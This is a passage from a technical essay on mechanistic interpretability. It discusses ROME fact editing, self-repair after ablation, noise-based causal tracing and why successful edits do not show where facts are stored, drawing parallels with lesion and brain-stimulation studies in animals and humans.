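ROME clearly does best here. Fine-tuning carries over to paraphrases but also produces the wrong answer for many nearby subjects, while limited fine-tuning often fails on paraphrases. But the percentages understate ROME's spread, because a prompt counts as changed only when the wrong answer overtakes the right one. The average gap between the two answers shrank by 16 percent in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it fell from 7.3 to 5.2 points, or 29 percent, although the share of prompts with the right answer ahead fell only from 83.0 to 78.9 percent.

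The choice of test prompts matters even more. On another dataset, zsRE, Meng and colleagues checked each edit against one unrelated fact. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2 percent of these correctly before editing and 23.2 percent after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning seemed almost harmless. They concluded that this test is not sensitive to damage, because a randomly chosen fact is unlikely to be near the edited one. Choosing neighbors that share an answer is better, but it could still miss the worst cases, since two subjects with the same answer may have quite different keys. A more direct test would pick the subjects with the largest values of s(k).

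The generated text shows side effects that neither score measures. After an edit stating that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text saying that he collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit had clearly spread beyond the sentence used to make it. A change of profession implies different colleagues, but not the invention of a vaccine. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that, even after a successful edit, the model generates plausible new claims that have no basis in evidence. The edited model still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy, whereas two competing methods changed his field to medicine.

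Meng and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to compare text from models edited with ROME and with limited fine-tuning, using 50 inserted facts. The volunteers were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. The researchers took this as a sign that ROME had reduced fluency somewhat in a way their automatic measures had missed.

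These measurements date from 2022 and come from small models, so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest. In 2025, Youssef and colleagues studied a set of models that included newer ones and suspected overfitting, which would be a cause of spread that doesn't depend on the keys. If the search for v\* overfits, v\* − Wk\* may be longer than necessary, and the change at every overlapping key grows in proportion.

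### Many edits in a row

A second edit can also disturb the first. Suppose the researcher has already edited the key k₁ = (1, 0) and now edits k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with the same C. The first edit passed 20 percent of its change to k₂. For the second edit, the numerator is still 4/15, but the denominator is k₂ᵀC⁻¹k₂ = 52/75, so k₁ receives 5/13, or about 38 percent, of the second change, and its output is no longer exactly what the researcher set.

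ROME does nothing specific to prevent later edits from disturbing earlier ones. It computes the matrix C once, from Wikipedia text, so the formula protects keys that are common there and gives no extra weight to those the researcher has just edited. Even small overlaps could add up over a long series. Suppose each of 1,000 later edits also changes the output for the first edited key, k₁, by 1 percent of the edit's full change, and all the full changes are the same size. If the changes point in unrelated directions, their total effect on k₁ will typically be about √1,000 × 1 percent, or 32 percent of a full edit. If they all point the same way, it will be ten times a full edit. Real edits should fall between these extremes, and a batch of edits that all move buildings to Paris would probably be closer to ten times a full edit.

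This problem arises because the researcher makes the edits one after another, not because one matrix can't accommodate both. In the example, k₁ and k₂ point in different directions, so a single matrix can return the desired output for both if the researcher solves for them together. Meng and colleagues developed a separate method for making many edits at once.

Gupta and colleagues made a long run of edits with corrected code and saw no sudden collapses, but the model may still have slowly lost earlier edits or other facts, because a model can keep writing fluent text while its answers drift. A researcher can check for this drift after every edit by multiplying the new matrix by each earlier key and comparing the result with the output the earlier edit was meant to produce.

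## Downstream disturbance, compensation and unnatural activity

An intervention can mislead even when it directly changes only its target. Parts that normally receive input from the target now receive something different, and they may stop doing jobs that don't depend on the target, which makes it look more important than it is. Or other parts may compensate for the loss, making the target look less important.

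### Skills that survive a lesion but not silencing

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the first problem in rats and songbirds in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, each with its own precise sequence of paw movements. Earlier work had shown that rats keep this skill after lesions destroy the motor cortex. When Otchy and colleagues instead used muscimol to silence part of the motor cortex in five trained rats, the rats' movements became irregular and their success rate fell sharply, although the drug probably reached far less tissue than the lesions had destroyed. The team later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days after the operation it performed as well as before.

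Activating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill in five other rats, even though the same light produced no visible movement in a resting animal.

The songbird experiments targeted Nif, a cluster of neurons that sends excitatory input to another cluster, HVC, which is thought to generate the song's timing. When the team destroyed Nif with a toxin in five adult zebra finches, the birds resumed singing two days later, and their songs were close to normal. When the team silenced Nif with muscimol in five birds, the birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but they produced variable, unstructured sounds like those of young birds just starting to learn. The drug had no such effect when the team injected it slightly above Nif and closer to HVC, so the effect was probably not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

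One would conclude from the silencing results alone that Nif contributes something essential to the song, and from the lesion results alone that it contributes nothing.

### How the song recovered without Nif

The birds with lesions did not sing on the first day, so the team could not tell how the damage would have affected their songs in the first hours. To find out, the researchers placed electrodes in Nif and HVC and recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side with a current. The current destroyed more than 80 percent of Nif in 4 of 11 birds, and most of the analysis uses those four.

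Spontaneous activity in HVC dropped immediately, then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 ± 1.5 hours. If the recovery was exponential, HVC regained about 63 percent of the loss in that time. The birds resumed singing after a little over an hour on average, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. By the second day the song was back to normal. The pattern of HVC activity during singing also returned, and by the third day it differed from the original by no more than the usual drift in such recordings. The more of Nif a lesion had destroyed, the more HVC's activity changed, which suggests that the change came from the loss of Nif input rather than some general effect of the current.

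Otchy and colleagues modeled HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons sets off the next, with extra excitation from Nif. Without that excitation, many model neurons no longer reached their firing threshold, so activity traveled more slowly along the chain and often stopped before the end. The chain worked again once the neurons had lowered their thresholds enough to restore their usual activity, a form of homeostatic regulation. As the model predicted, real birds sang more slowly and broke off early more often after the lesion, and both problems then disappeared. Strengthening the neurons' inputs or changing their electrical resistance worked just as well in the model, so its match with the birds' behavior doesn't identify the mechanism.

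HVC therefore needed input from Nif to stay excitable, but the song's structure came from elsewhere. Otchy and colleagues call an area like Nif permissive, meaning that a behavior needs its activity in the short term but gets no essential information from it. An instructive area supplies essential information or computation. Silencing Nif made it seem more important than it was because this also stopped HVC from functioning normally, and the drug's effect was too brief for HVC to readjust.

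Practice can't explain the recovery. The five birds that lost Nif on both sides had not sung since the operation, and the rats had not touched the lever, yet each animal regained its own version of the skill. For the rats, though, the downstream explanation is only an inference, because nobody had identified which circuits produce the lever presses.

Neurologists call the temporary effects of local brain damage on distant regions diaschisis. Otchy and colleagues suggest that the same kind of readjustment may help explain why some stroke patients improve without rehabilitation.

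### Recovery with two possible explanations

An animal may also recover because another area has learned to do what the lost one did. Newsome and Pare's monkeys practiced every day after their MT lesions, so their recovery could have come from either process. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, faced the same ambiguity with lesions to the primary visual cortex of mice. Mice trained to detect faint patterns did much worse the day after the lesion and mostly recovered over the following week. The lesion also led to the loss of many neurons in the visual thalamus, which might explain why the recovery was incomplete.

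The team then silenced the area with light in 13 mice, in three stages:

1. With the light on during a third of the trials, the mice did badly on those trials.
2. With the light on for whole sessions, the mice had largely recovered by the first full day.
3. When the team went back to a third of the trials, the deficit returned within a day.

If other areas had readjusted to the missing input, as HVC did, the third stage should have had little effect. Those areas might have reverted to their old state between sessions, when the visual cortex was working normally, but then the mice should also have done badly at the start of each second-stage session, and they didn't. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally rely on the visual cortex for the task and can switch to other areas when it is unavailable.

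The light reduced firing by about 76 percent, so the mice may have recovered partly by learning to use the remaining activity. The recovery after lesions suggests this isn't the whole explanation.

### Why a transformer does not recover over time

Comparing temporary with permanent loss exposed the error about Nif. That comparison is not available for a transformer with fixed weights, because nothing carries over from one run to the next and both kinds of loss therefore have the same effect.

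The nearest substitute would be to remove the component and train the model further. But training could reteach the model the lost fact, as an animal could recover through practice. To rule this out, researchers would have to exclude the fact from the training text, as Otchy and colleagues kept their rats away from the lever. Any recovery would then have to come from changes in how the remaining layers work together.

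A quicker test compares two kinds of ablation. Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average, which removes only what varies between inputs. If an answer survives mean ablation but not zero ablation, the component probably supplied a steady background that later layers need, much as Nif did for HVC, rather than information about the question.

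### Measuring self-repair by freezing later components

When part of a transformer is ablated, later components often change their output within the same run in ways that offset the loss, which is known as self-repair. One of the earliest examples came from GPT-2 Small, which completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". When researchers ablated the attention heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads that normally contribute little did part of the copying instead.

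To measure self-repair, a researcher has to know what the ablation would have done if no later component had reacted, and can find this out by freezing the later components. Researchers usually work with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, because a token's logit is roughly the sum of every component's contribution. Suppose the logit of "Seattle" is 11.2. One head contributes 2.0, a later MLP layer contributes −0.8, a possible backup head contributes nothing, and everything else adds up to 10.

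1. The researcher replaces the first head's output with its output on an unrelated prompt, which contributes nothing to "Seattle". Every later component is frozen: the researcher overwrites its output with the value from the clean run. The logit falls to 9.2, so the direct effect of the ablation is −2.0.
2. The researcher repeats the run without freezing anything. The MLP layer now contributes −0.1 instead of −0.8, and the backup head contributes 0.5. The logit is 10.4, so the total effect is −0.8.
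3. The difference between the two effects is 1.2. This is the indirect effect, the part that passes through later components, and here it offsets 60 percent of the loss.

(In causal tracing, "indirect effect" refers to what the subject's name does through one restored state. Here it means what the ablated head does through everything after it.)

The researcher can also unfreeze later components one at a time to see which ones reacted. Meng and colleagues did something similar when they held the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The equivalent experiment in a finch would be to silence Nif while making every HVC neuron fire as it does during normal song. The song would presumably survive, which would show directly that silencing Nif disrupts song by disturbing HVC.

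### How much of the loss a model makes up

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-weight version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and recorded how the direct effects of later layers changed.

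In one example from "The Hydra Effect", ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the right answer. Late MLP layers normally lower the score of the model's top answer, and they lowered it less once the layer that promoted this answer was ablated. In the middle of the network, where the effects were strongest, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92 percent of the variance in the compensation.

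One earlier suggestion was that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because they found self-repair in a DeepMind model trained without dropout.

These experiments removed whole layers and used only factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several models on ordinary text, using a million tokens for some of the models. They found self-repair in the later layers of every model, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the later layers overcompensated, and the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the direct effect was a poor predictor of what ablation would do.

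A researcher who ranks components by the damage that ablation causes may therefore miss an important one. Rushing and Nanda think this is often tolerable when the goal is only to list the components that matter, because a few matter far more than the rest and would still stand out if their measured effect shrank. Underestimating effects is a bigger problem for borderline components and for claims about how much a component contributes.

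### Self-repair from rescaling alone

Some self-repair doesn't require any later attention head or MLP layer to react. Before a transformer computes its logits, it normalizes the residual stream, dividing it by a number proportional to the stream's length. A head that supports the right answer often writes in a similar direction to other components, so removing its output shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies the remaining outputs.

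Let S be the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it. If nothing else changes, Rushing and Nanda show that

- change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

Suppose that the original logit is 15, the direct effect of the ablation is −0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21, because the 2 percent change in the divisor offsets more than half of the direct effect.

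The size of this effect depends on the type of ablation. For one head in a small model, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2 percent of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank for 91 percent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, for 99 percent with mean ablation, and for all with zero ablation. They estimate that normalization offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect across many layers and models, but warn that this figure is only a rough indication.

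Much of the rest came from individual neurons that normally counteract the head. On more than 40 percent of the tokens examined in one model with 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10 percent of a head's direct effect. But different neurons did this on different prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest contributors on more than 16 percent of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

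### Components that already oppose the signal

Two papers from 2026 give a more orderly picture, though on much narrower tasks. One of them, *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tests whether backup heads respond to any damage of a certain size or only to the loss of particular heads. It uses a method for finding backups, scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The method scored about 0.94 when the researchers removed the three heads that the backups normally stand in for. It scored only 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads, using the 16 out of 5,000 random sets that best matched the original three in depth and in the damage their removal caused. The backups' response therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is doing.

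Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. On their account, the compensating components already oppose the signal in the intact model, rather than switching on after the damage, and an ablation gives them less to oppose.

The team asked four models from different developers whether statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, one or two neurons in the middle or later layers carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of just deleting this signal, the team varied it on a scale they call dose:

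- λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here v is the value the researcher gives the neuron, m is the midpoint between its normal values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner statement minus its value on the original. Suppose that a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m = 4 and Δ = −4:

| The researcher sets the neuron to | v | Dose λ |
|---|---|---|
| its normal value on the true statement | 6 | 1 |
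| its average over some other set of prompts | 5 | 0.5 |
| the midpoint | 4 | 0 |
| its value on the false statement | 2 | −1 |
| zero | 0 | −2 |

In this example, mean ablation leaves half of the signal in place and zero ablation pushes the neuron's activation well past its value on the false statement, so neither simply removes the information. The size of the change in activation also differs from prompt to prompt, which may explain some of the noise in earlier measurements.

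Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right verdict at different doses. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a sloping straight line between λ = 1 and λ = −1:

- contribution = own part + γλ

In 52 cases γ was negative, so the component worked against the verdict more strongly when the signal was stronger. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights. In Google's Gemma, one counterweight's contribution went from −2.1 to +3.9 as they weakened the signal and then reversed it. If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat until the signal fell below some level. Each line, fitted to three doses, predicted the results at two intermediate doses with a typical error of 9 percent of the component's range.

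This is good evidence that many compensating components act all the time, at least on this task. But the team chose components whose output favors or suppresses words related to truth and falsity, and read the answer at a single token. This setup doesn't represent ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda found a lot of noise. The two papers also disagree about normalization, which accounts for at most 4.5 percent of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. The interventions may explain this difference, since swapping one neuron's value for another natural value doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm as removing a head does.

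If the account is right, self-repair is quite unlike HVC's recovery. HVC's neurons changed over the hours after the loss of Nif, whereas a counterweight computes the same function before and after the ablation, and only its input changes.

Causal tracing restores activations instead of removing them, but its scores are also net effects. When a researcher restores a clean state at "le", the last token of "Space Needle", any later component that counteracts "Seattle" will do so again. ROME's search for v\* automatically accounts for such reactions, but the resulting vector may have to be strong enough to overcome them, which would make it a poor guide to what the layer normally supplies.

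### How the choice of corruption changes a trace

Interventions can also create activity that would never occur naturally. Each pulse of current through an electrode makes many nearby axons fire at almost the same moment, which they would rarely do otherwise. In a transformer, noise, zeros and patched activations can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Zero ablation clearly does this if a component's output is normally never close to zero.

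The noise added in causal tracing is another source of unnatural activity. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with replacing the subject by a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" by "The Colosseum". With replacement, the corrupted prompt is still an ordinary sentence and has its own answer. They tested 145 pairs of factual prompts on GPT-2 XL, the model in which Meng and colleagues had found the early MLP site.

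With noise, the effect of restoring the MLP layers at the last subject token had a clear peak around layer 16. With replacement, the peak was barely noticeable. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers were restored at once.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings as well as removing information. They tested this on the task with John and Mary. On ordinary prompts, the heads that copy the name gave an average of 58 percent of their attention to the right one. When noise was added to John's second mention, these heads gave 26 percent to the right name and 21 percent to the wrong one. Zhang and Nanda then restored a group of earlier heads that largely control where the copying heads attend. This fully recovered the model's performance when they had corrupted the prompt by replacement, but recovered only about half of it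 when they had used noise.

They don't claim that results from noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacement gave the sharper peak. The two methods also test somewhat different things. Noise hides everything about the subject, while replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum preserves what they share, such as being famous European landmarks. Restoring a clean state after replacement therefore tests only information that distinguishes the two. The weaker peak under replacement might mean that the MLP layers around layer 16 contribute a lot of information that landmarks share. That would fit the earlier suspicion that these layers partly identify the subject instead of only looking up its city.

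The choice of score matters as well. Zhang and Nanda compared the probability of the right answer with the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus that of a specific wrong answer. They added up the effects at the last token of the subject and at its middle tokens, and divided the first total by the second:

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
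| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A researcher who used replacement and probability would conclude that the last subject token is by far the most important, whereas with noise and logit difference the middle tokens would seem to matter more.

Measuring effects by probability also tends to miss components that work against the right answer, because a probability, unlike a logit, can't fall below zero. In the task with John and Mary, replacement reduced the probability of the right name to 3 percent, so a harmful component could lower it by at most 3 more percentage points. One head known to harm performance went undetected for this reason.

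Zhang and Nanda also tested restoring several layers at once. For windows of ten layers, as in the original work, the peak effect was 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. This could happen because the layers work together, or because restoring a block of layers keeps corrupted information from flowing between them. They recommend using replacement where a suitable substitute exists, scoring by logit difference, and testing single layers before windows.

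### When an unnatural state misleads

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) ask when it matters that an intervention produces an unnatural state. Such states can arise even if every inserted value is natural. Suppose that the natural states of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the origin. Similarly, in causal tracing, the clean state at "le" is natural, but it never normally occurs alongside noisy states for "Space" and "Need".

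The team checked three common methods, and all three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from one another. The first method adds the average difference between two groups of activations to the model's activations. The second passes activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break them down into interpretable features. The third, distributed alignment search, learns which directions in the activations represent a particular variable and swaps only those between runs.

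Some of these differences are harmless. If the next weight matrix W maps the added vector v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, and the rest of the network receives the same input as it would without v. More generally, a change that never affects the output of a set of layers does not undermine a claim about what those layers compute, though it could still undermine a claim about the steps inside them.

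The harmful differences activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, meaning parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs but influence the result under an intervention. They constructed a small network to show how this can happen. It adds up the outputs of three units, and a positive total means class A. Each class has two natural states. To turn class B into class A, the researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

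| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Judged by the answers alone, the intervention works in both cases. But in the first case the answer changes because of unit 3, which is never active on natural inputs. When the researcher moves the altered state to the nearest point between the natural A states, unit 3 becomes inactive and the network no longer answers A.

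That nearest point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is also the average of the two A states, and the network doesn't classify it as A. An average of natural states can therefore be unnatural, which is a reason for caution about mean ablation.

A change may also have no visible effect in the contexts a researcher tests but alter the answer in others. Grant and colleagues point out that nobody can test every context, so they recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the network from its natural states.

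Grant and colleagues train the intervention to keep altered states close to natural ones. Distributed alignment search normally learns its directions by checking whether a swap produces the intended answer. They added a penalty on the distance between the altered state and the average of natural states with the same values for the relevant variables. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty made the altered states more natural without reducing accuracy. In a simulated task with ten classes, training on the distance alone cut the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99 percent either way. The directions learned from distance alone also worked better on classes left out of training.

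Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't remove it, and that they have no general way to tell harmful differences from harmless ones. Their penalty also requires a trained part, which causal tracing lacks, so researchers using causal tracing can only choose a milder corruption and measure how unnatural the resulting states are. ROME does have a trained part, the search for v\*. Neither of the two terms that the search minimizes measures how far v\* lies from layer 18's normal outputs, so a similar penalty might help there.

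## Why a successful edit does not show where a fact is stored

In 1934, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated on a 14-year-old girl with epilepsy while she was awake. He stimulated her right temporal lobe, trying to reproduce the fright that came before her seizures, and she cried out that a crowd of people was yelling at her for doing something wrong. When asked about the voices, she said she could hear her mother and brothers. Sjöberg (2022), in *Brain stimulation and elicited memories*, describes this as presumably the first of Penfield's "experiential phenomena", in which a current makes a conscious patient aware of some earlier experience.

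Producing a specific piece of content by intervening at one site does not show that the content is stored there. Penfield compared the effect of brain stimulation to setting a wire recorder or a strip of film in motion, and inferred that the brain keeps a permanent record of conscious experience. Concluding from the Space Needle edit that the intervention reached the place where the fact is stored is a similar inference.

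### What Penfield's patients remembered

The experiences were vivid and seemed to depend on the current. They stopped as soon as Penfield stopped stimulating and returned when he started again, according to *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history of brain stimulation.

They were also rare. In their 1963 survey, Penfield and Phanor Perot counted such responses in 40 of the 520 patients whose temporal lobes they had stimulated. Sjöberg puts the published total at about 112 patients and notes that surgeons rarely see the effect today, although they often stimulate the cortex of awake patients during tumor operations. In one trial, researchers stimulated the fornix, a fiber bundle connected to the hippocampus, in 42 people with Alzheimer's disease, and 20 of them had flashbacks. But the rate per attempt can be much lower. *Optimal deep brain stimulation sites and networks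 for stimulation of the fornix* reports flashbacks from only 66 of 2,054 stimulation volumes (the regions of tissue that different settings stimulate) in 39 patients, or about 3 percent. Those 66 tended to involve a tract that connects the two temporal lobes, so the current may have acted on passing fibers.

Textbook accounts of Penfield's work report that patients could still remember an episode after he had removed the cortex where stimulation had evoked it. Removing that tissue should have erased the memory if it had been stored there. So if these accounts are right, the current either triggered a memory stored elsewhere or produced something that was not a memory.

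The psychologist Ulric Neisser argued for the second possibility in the 1960s. He pointed out that an experience can feel familiar without being a memory and can be vivid without being accurate. He also pointed out that remembering some trivial events doesn't show that the brain records all of them. The patients' reports reminded him of dreams, which people construct from familiar material.

Sjöberg uses this to explain how such a false memory could arise. People infer the source of a memory from what the mental image is like, and they sometimes get it wrong. In one systematic review, every report of remembered music or voices came from stimulation close to the primary auditory cortex. The current may therefore have produced a vague impression of sound, which the patient, with some prompting from the surgeon, interpreted as a family scene.

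Controlled tests give this account some support. In one, patients saw faces and angled lines and later had to pick them out from several options. When surgeons stimulated the superior temporal gyrus during the choice, patients more often claimed to remember items they had not seen. Sjöberg concludes from such results that the flashbacks are errors of the same kind. The results don't establish this, because a region that helps retrieve real memories could also produce errors when a current disrupts it. Nobody has independent records of the events the patients described, so the published cases can't show whether the flashbacks were real memories.

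Researchers make up the new answer in a ROME edit, so the model clearly had not stored it beforehand. Penfield at least evoked the content that he thought the brain had stored. A ROME edit produces the new answer, but people usually conclude from it that the edited weights used to hold the old one, "Seattle".

### Editing at layers that tracing did not pick

Meng and colleagues averaged over many facts and found that causal tracing and editing both gave the best results in the middle layers, so the two methods appear to agree on average. If tracing shows where the model stores each fact, they should also agree for individual facts, and an edit should work best at the layers where that fact's trace is strongest.

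*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, could already produce. The traces varied widely, and many facts had their strongest effect at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME and its successor MEMIT, which edits many facts at once, usually edit this model somewhere in layers 4 to 9.

The team then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn. They measured success by the rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that the edit achieved:

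- rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

An edit that raises the probability of "Paris" from 2 to 90 percent gains 0.88 out of a possible 0.98, so it scores about 90 percent. The trace restored the MLP outputs of five neighboring layers and measured how much of the lost probability came back, using the token with the largest effect.

The average rewrite score was 99 percent at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and above 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's trace and the success of its edit was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse where the trace was stronger. At most other layers, it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explained:

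| Used to predict the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect alone | 1.6% |
| Edited layer alone | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once we know which layer the researchers edited, the trace adds 0.1 percentage points.

Nearly every edit scores above 96 percent, which leaves little variation for the trace to predict, so the near-zero correlation is partly a ceiling effect. Much of the 94.7 percent probably comes from the poor results at the last layer. But the high scores are also the main problem with inferring where a fact is stored from where an edit works, because edits succeed even far from the layer where the fact's trace peaks. For example, an edit at layer 6 works for a fact whose trace peaks at layer 18, and one at layer 17 works for a fact whose trace peaks at layer 5.

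The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for the zsRE dataset, for traces at only the last subject token, and for a different localization method that sets activations to zero.

### Making the edit more like the trace

Inserting a false answer is a different task from restoring a true one, so Hase and colleagues tried versions of editing that come closer to tracing. One of their examples is the Autonomous University of Madrid, which is in Spain:

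| Version | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Intact | Make "Sweden" more probable |
| Tracing Reversal | Intact | Produce the answer that the model gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact Erasure | Intact | Make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact Amplification | Intact | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact Forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" more probable |

They combined these with four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance, which left much more room for the trace to help than in the first experiment. The trace still added at most 3.2 percentage points, so the ceiling effect can't be the whole explanation. It was hardly more useful for erasing a fact than for inserting one, even though one might expect a fact's location to matter most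 for erasure.

The clearest relationship was in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where the trace added about 3 points, compared with about 1.5 in the other versions. This makes sense because Fact Forcing and tracing both test what restores the right answer when noise has hidden the subject. Even here, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the trace to choose one.

### How an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere

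Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model adds at others. A simple example shows how. Suppose that layer 20 supplies the fact about the Space Needle by raising the logit of "Seattle" by 4, and that no other layer favors either city. "Seattle" then leads "Paris" by 4. A researcher now edits layer 6 so that it raises "Paris" by 10:

| | Layer 6 adds | Layer 20 adds | Result |
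|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | Nothing | 4 to "Seattle" | "Seattle" leads by 4 |
| After the edit | 10 to "Paris" | 4 to "Seattle" | "Paris" leads by 6 |

If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "Paris" rises from 1.8 to 99.8 percent, and the rewrite score is 99.7 percent. Yet layer 6 stored nothing about the building before the edit, and layer 20's contribution has not changed. In a real network, layer 6's output feeds into layer 20, so layer 20's contribution may change too. But Youssef and colleagues recovered original answers by deleting the strongest terms from edited matrices, which fits this account well.

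An edit can succeed even at a later layer than the one that supplies the fact, as long as it has enough influence on the output. In the example, an edit at layer 25 could also outweigh what layer 20 writes, because both layers write to the same residual stream.

Hase and colleagues summarize their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with earlier work, which found that randomly swapping a transformer's layers greatly damages its performance, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream. Meng and colleagues had instead taken the evidence on swapping as a sign that middle layers are largely interchangeable. An edit doesn't require full interchangeability, however, because the search for v\* finds a vector suited to the layers that follow, whereas a swapped layer still produces outputs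 suited to its old position.

### Optimal edits at random attention heads

Success at many layers does not seem to be peculiar to facts or to ROME. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* found the same problem with truthfulness, using the attention heads of Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. The test questions came from TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

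The experiment started from the truthfulness steering described earlier, whose success seemed to localize truthfulness in 16 heads. That method trains a probe on every head to distinguish true from false answers, then steers the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Steering them made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. As a control, the new study applied the same kind of steering to 16 random sets of 16 heads. The probe-selected heads did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect. Many researchers would have stopped there and concluded that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

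But the steering vectors came from the same activations as the probes. At a head where true and false answers look much alike, the average difference between them is mostly noise, so steering along it will do little, even if another vector at that head would work well. To compare locations fairly, the study searched for the best possible edit at each one. Using pairs of answers to the same question, it trained rank-one changes to make the true answer more probable relative to the false one. Applying this training to the whole model gave a nearly perfect balance of truthfulness and informativeness, which served as the standard.

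The best edits at the 16 probe-selected heads came close to that standard, and so did many of the best edits at the random heads, including heads where ordinary steering had failed. In a later test of edits to one head at a time, 5 of 24 randomly sampled heads worked as well as training the whole model, and none of the 5 had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the 1,024 heads would work as well, though a sample of 24 leaves a wide margin of error.

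As the study describes its method, the single-head edit can write only through the chosen head, but its strength depends on a dot product with the outputs of all the heads in that layer. The edit may therefore use information about truthfulness from the other 31 heads, which makes it less local than it sounds. Its success still doesn't show where that information is stored, because a researcher who saw only the successful edit would identify the wrong head.

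The probe-selected heads had a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model ranks fixed answers instead of writing its own, so they may have some connection with what the model represents as true. But success in changing what the model wrote was not evidence of that connection.

### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also succeed by using a route that the network never normally uses, as in Grant and colleagues' hidden pathways. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had earlier described a version that applies directly to fact editing. The paper concerns methods that patch only one direction in a network's activations and take a change in the output as evidence that this direction represents the variable of interest.

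Consider a small network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden neurons with activations (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second activation plus the third. The neurons have different roles:

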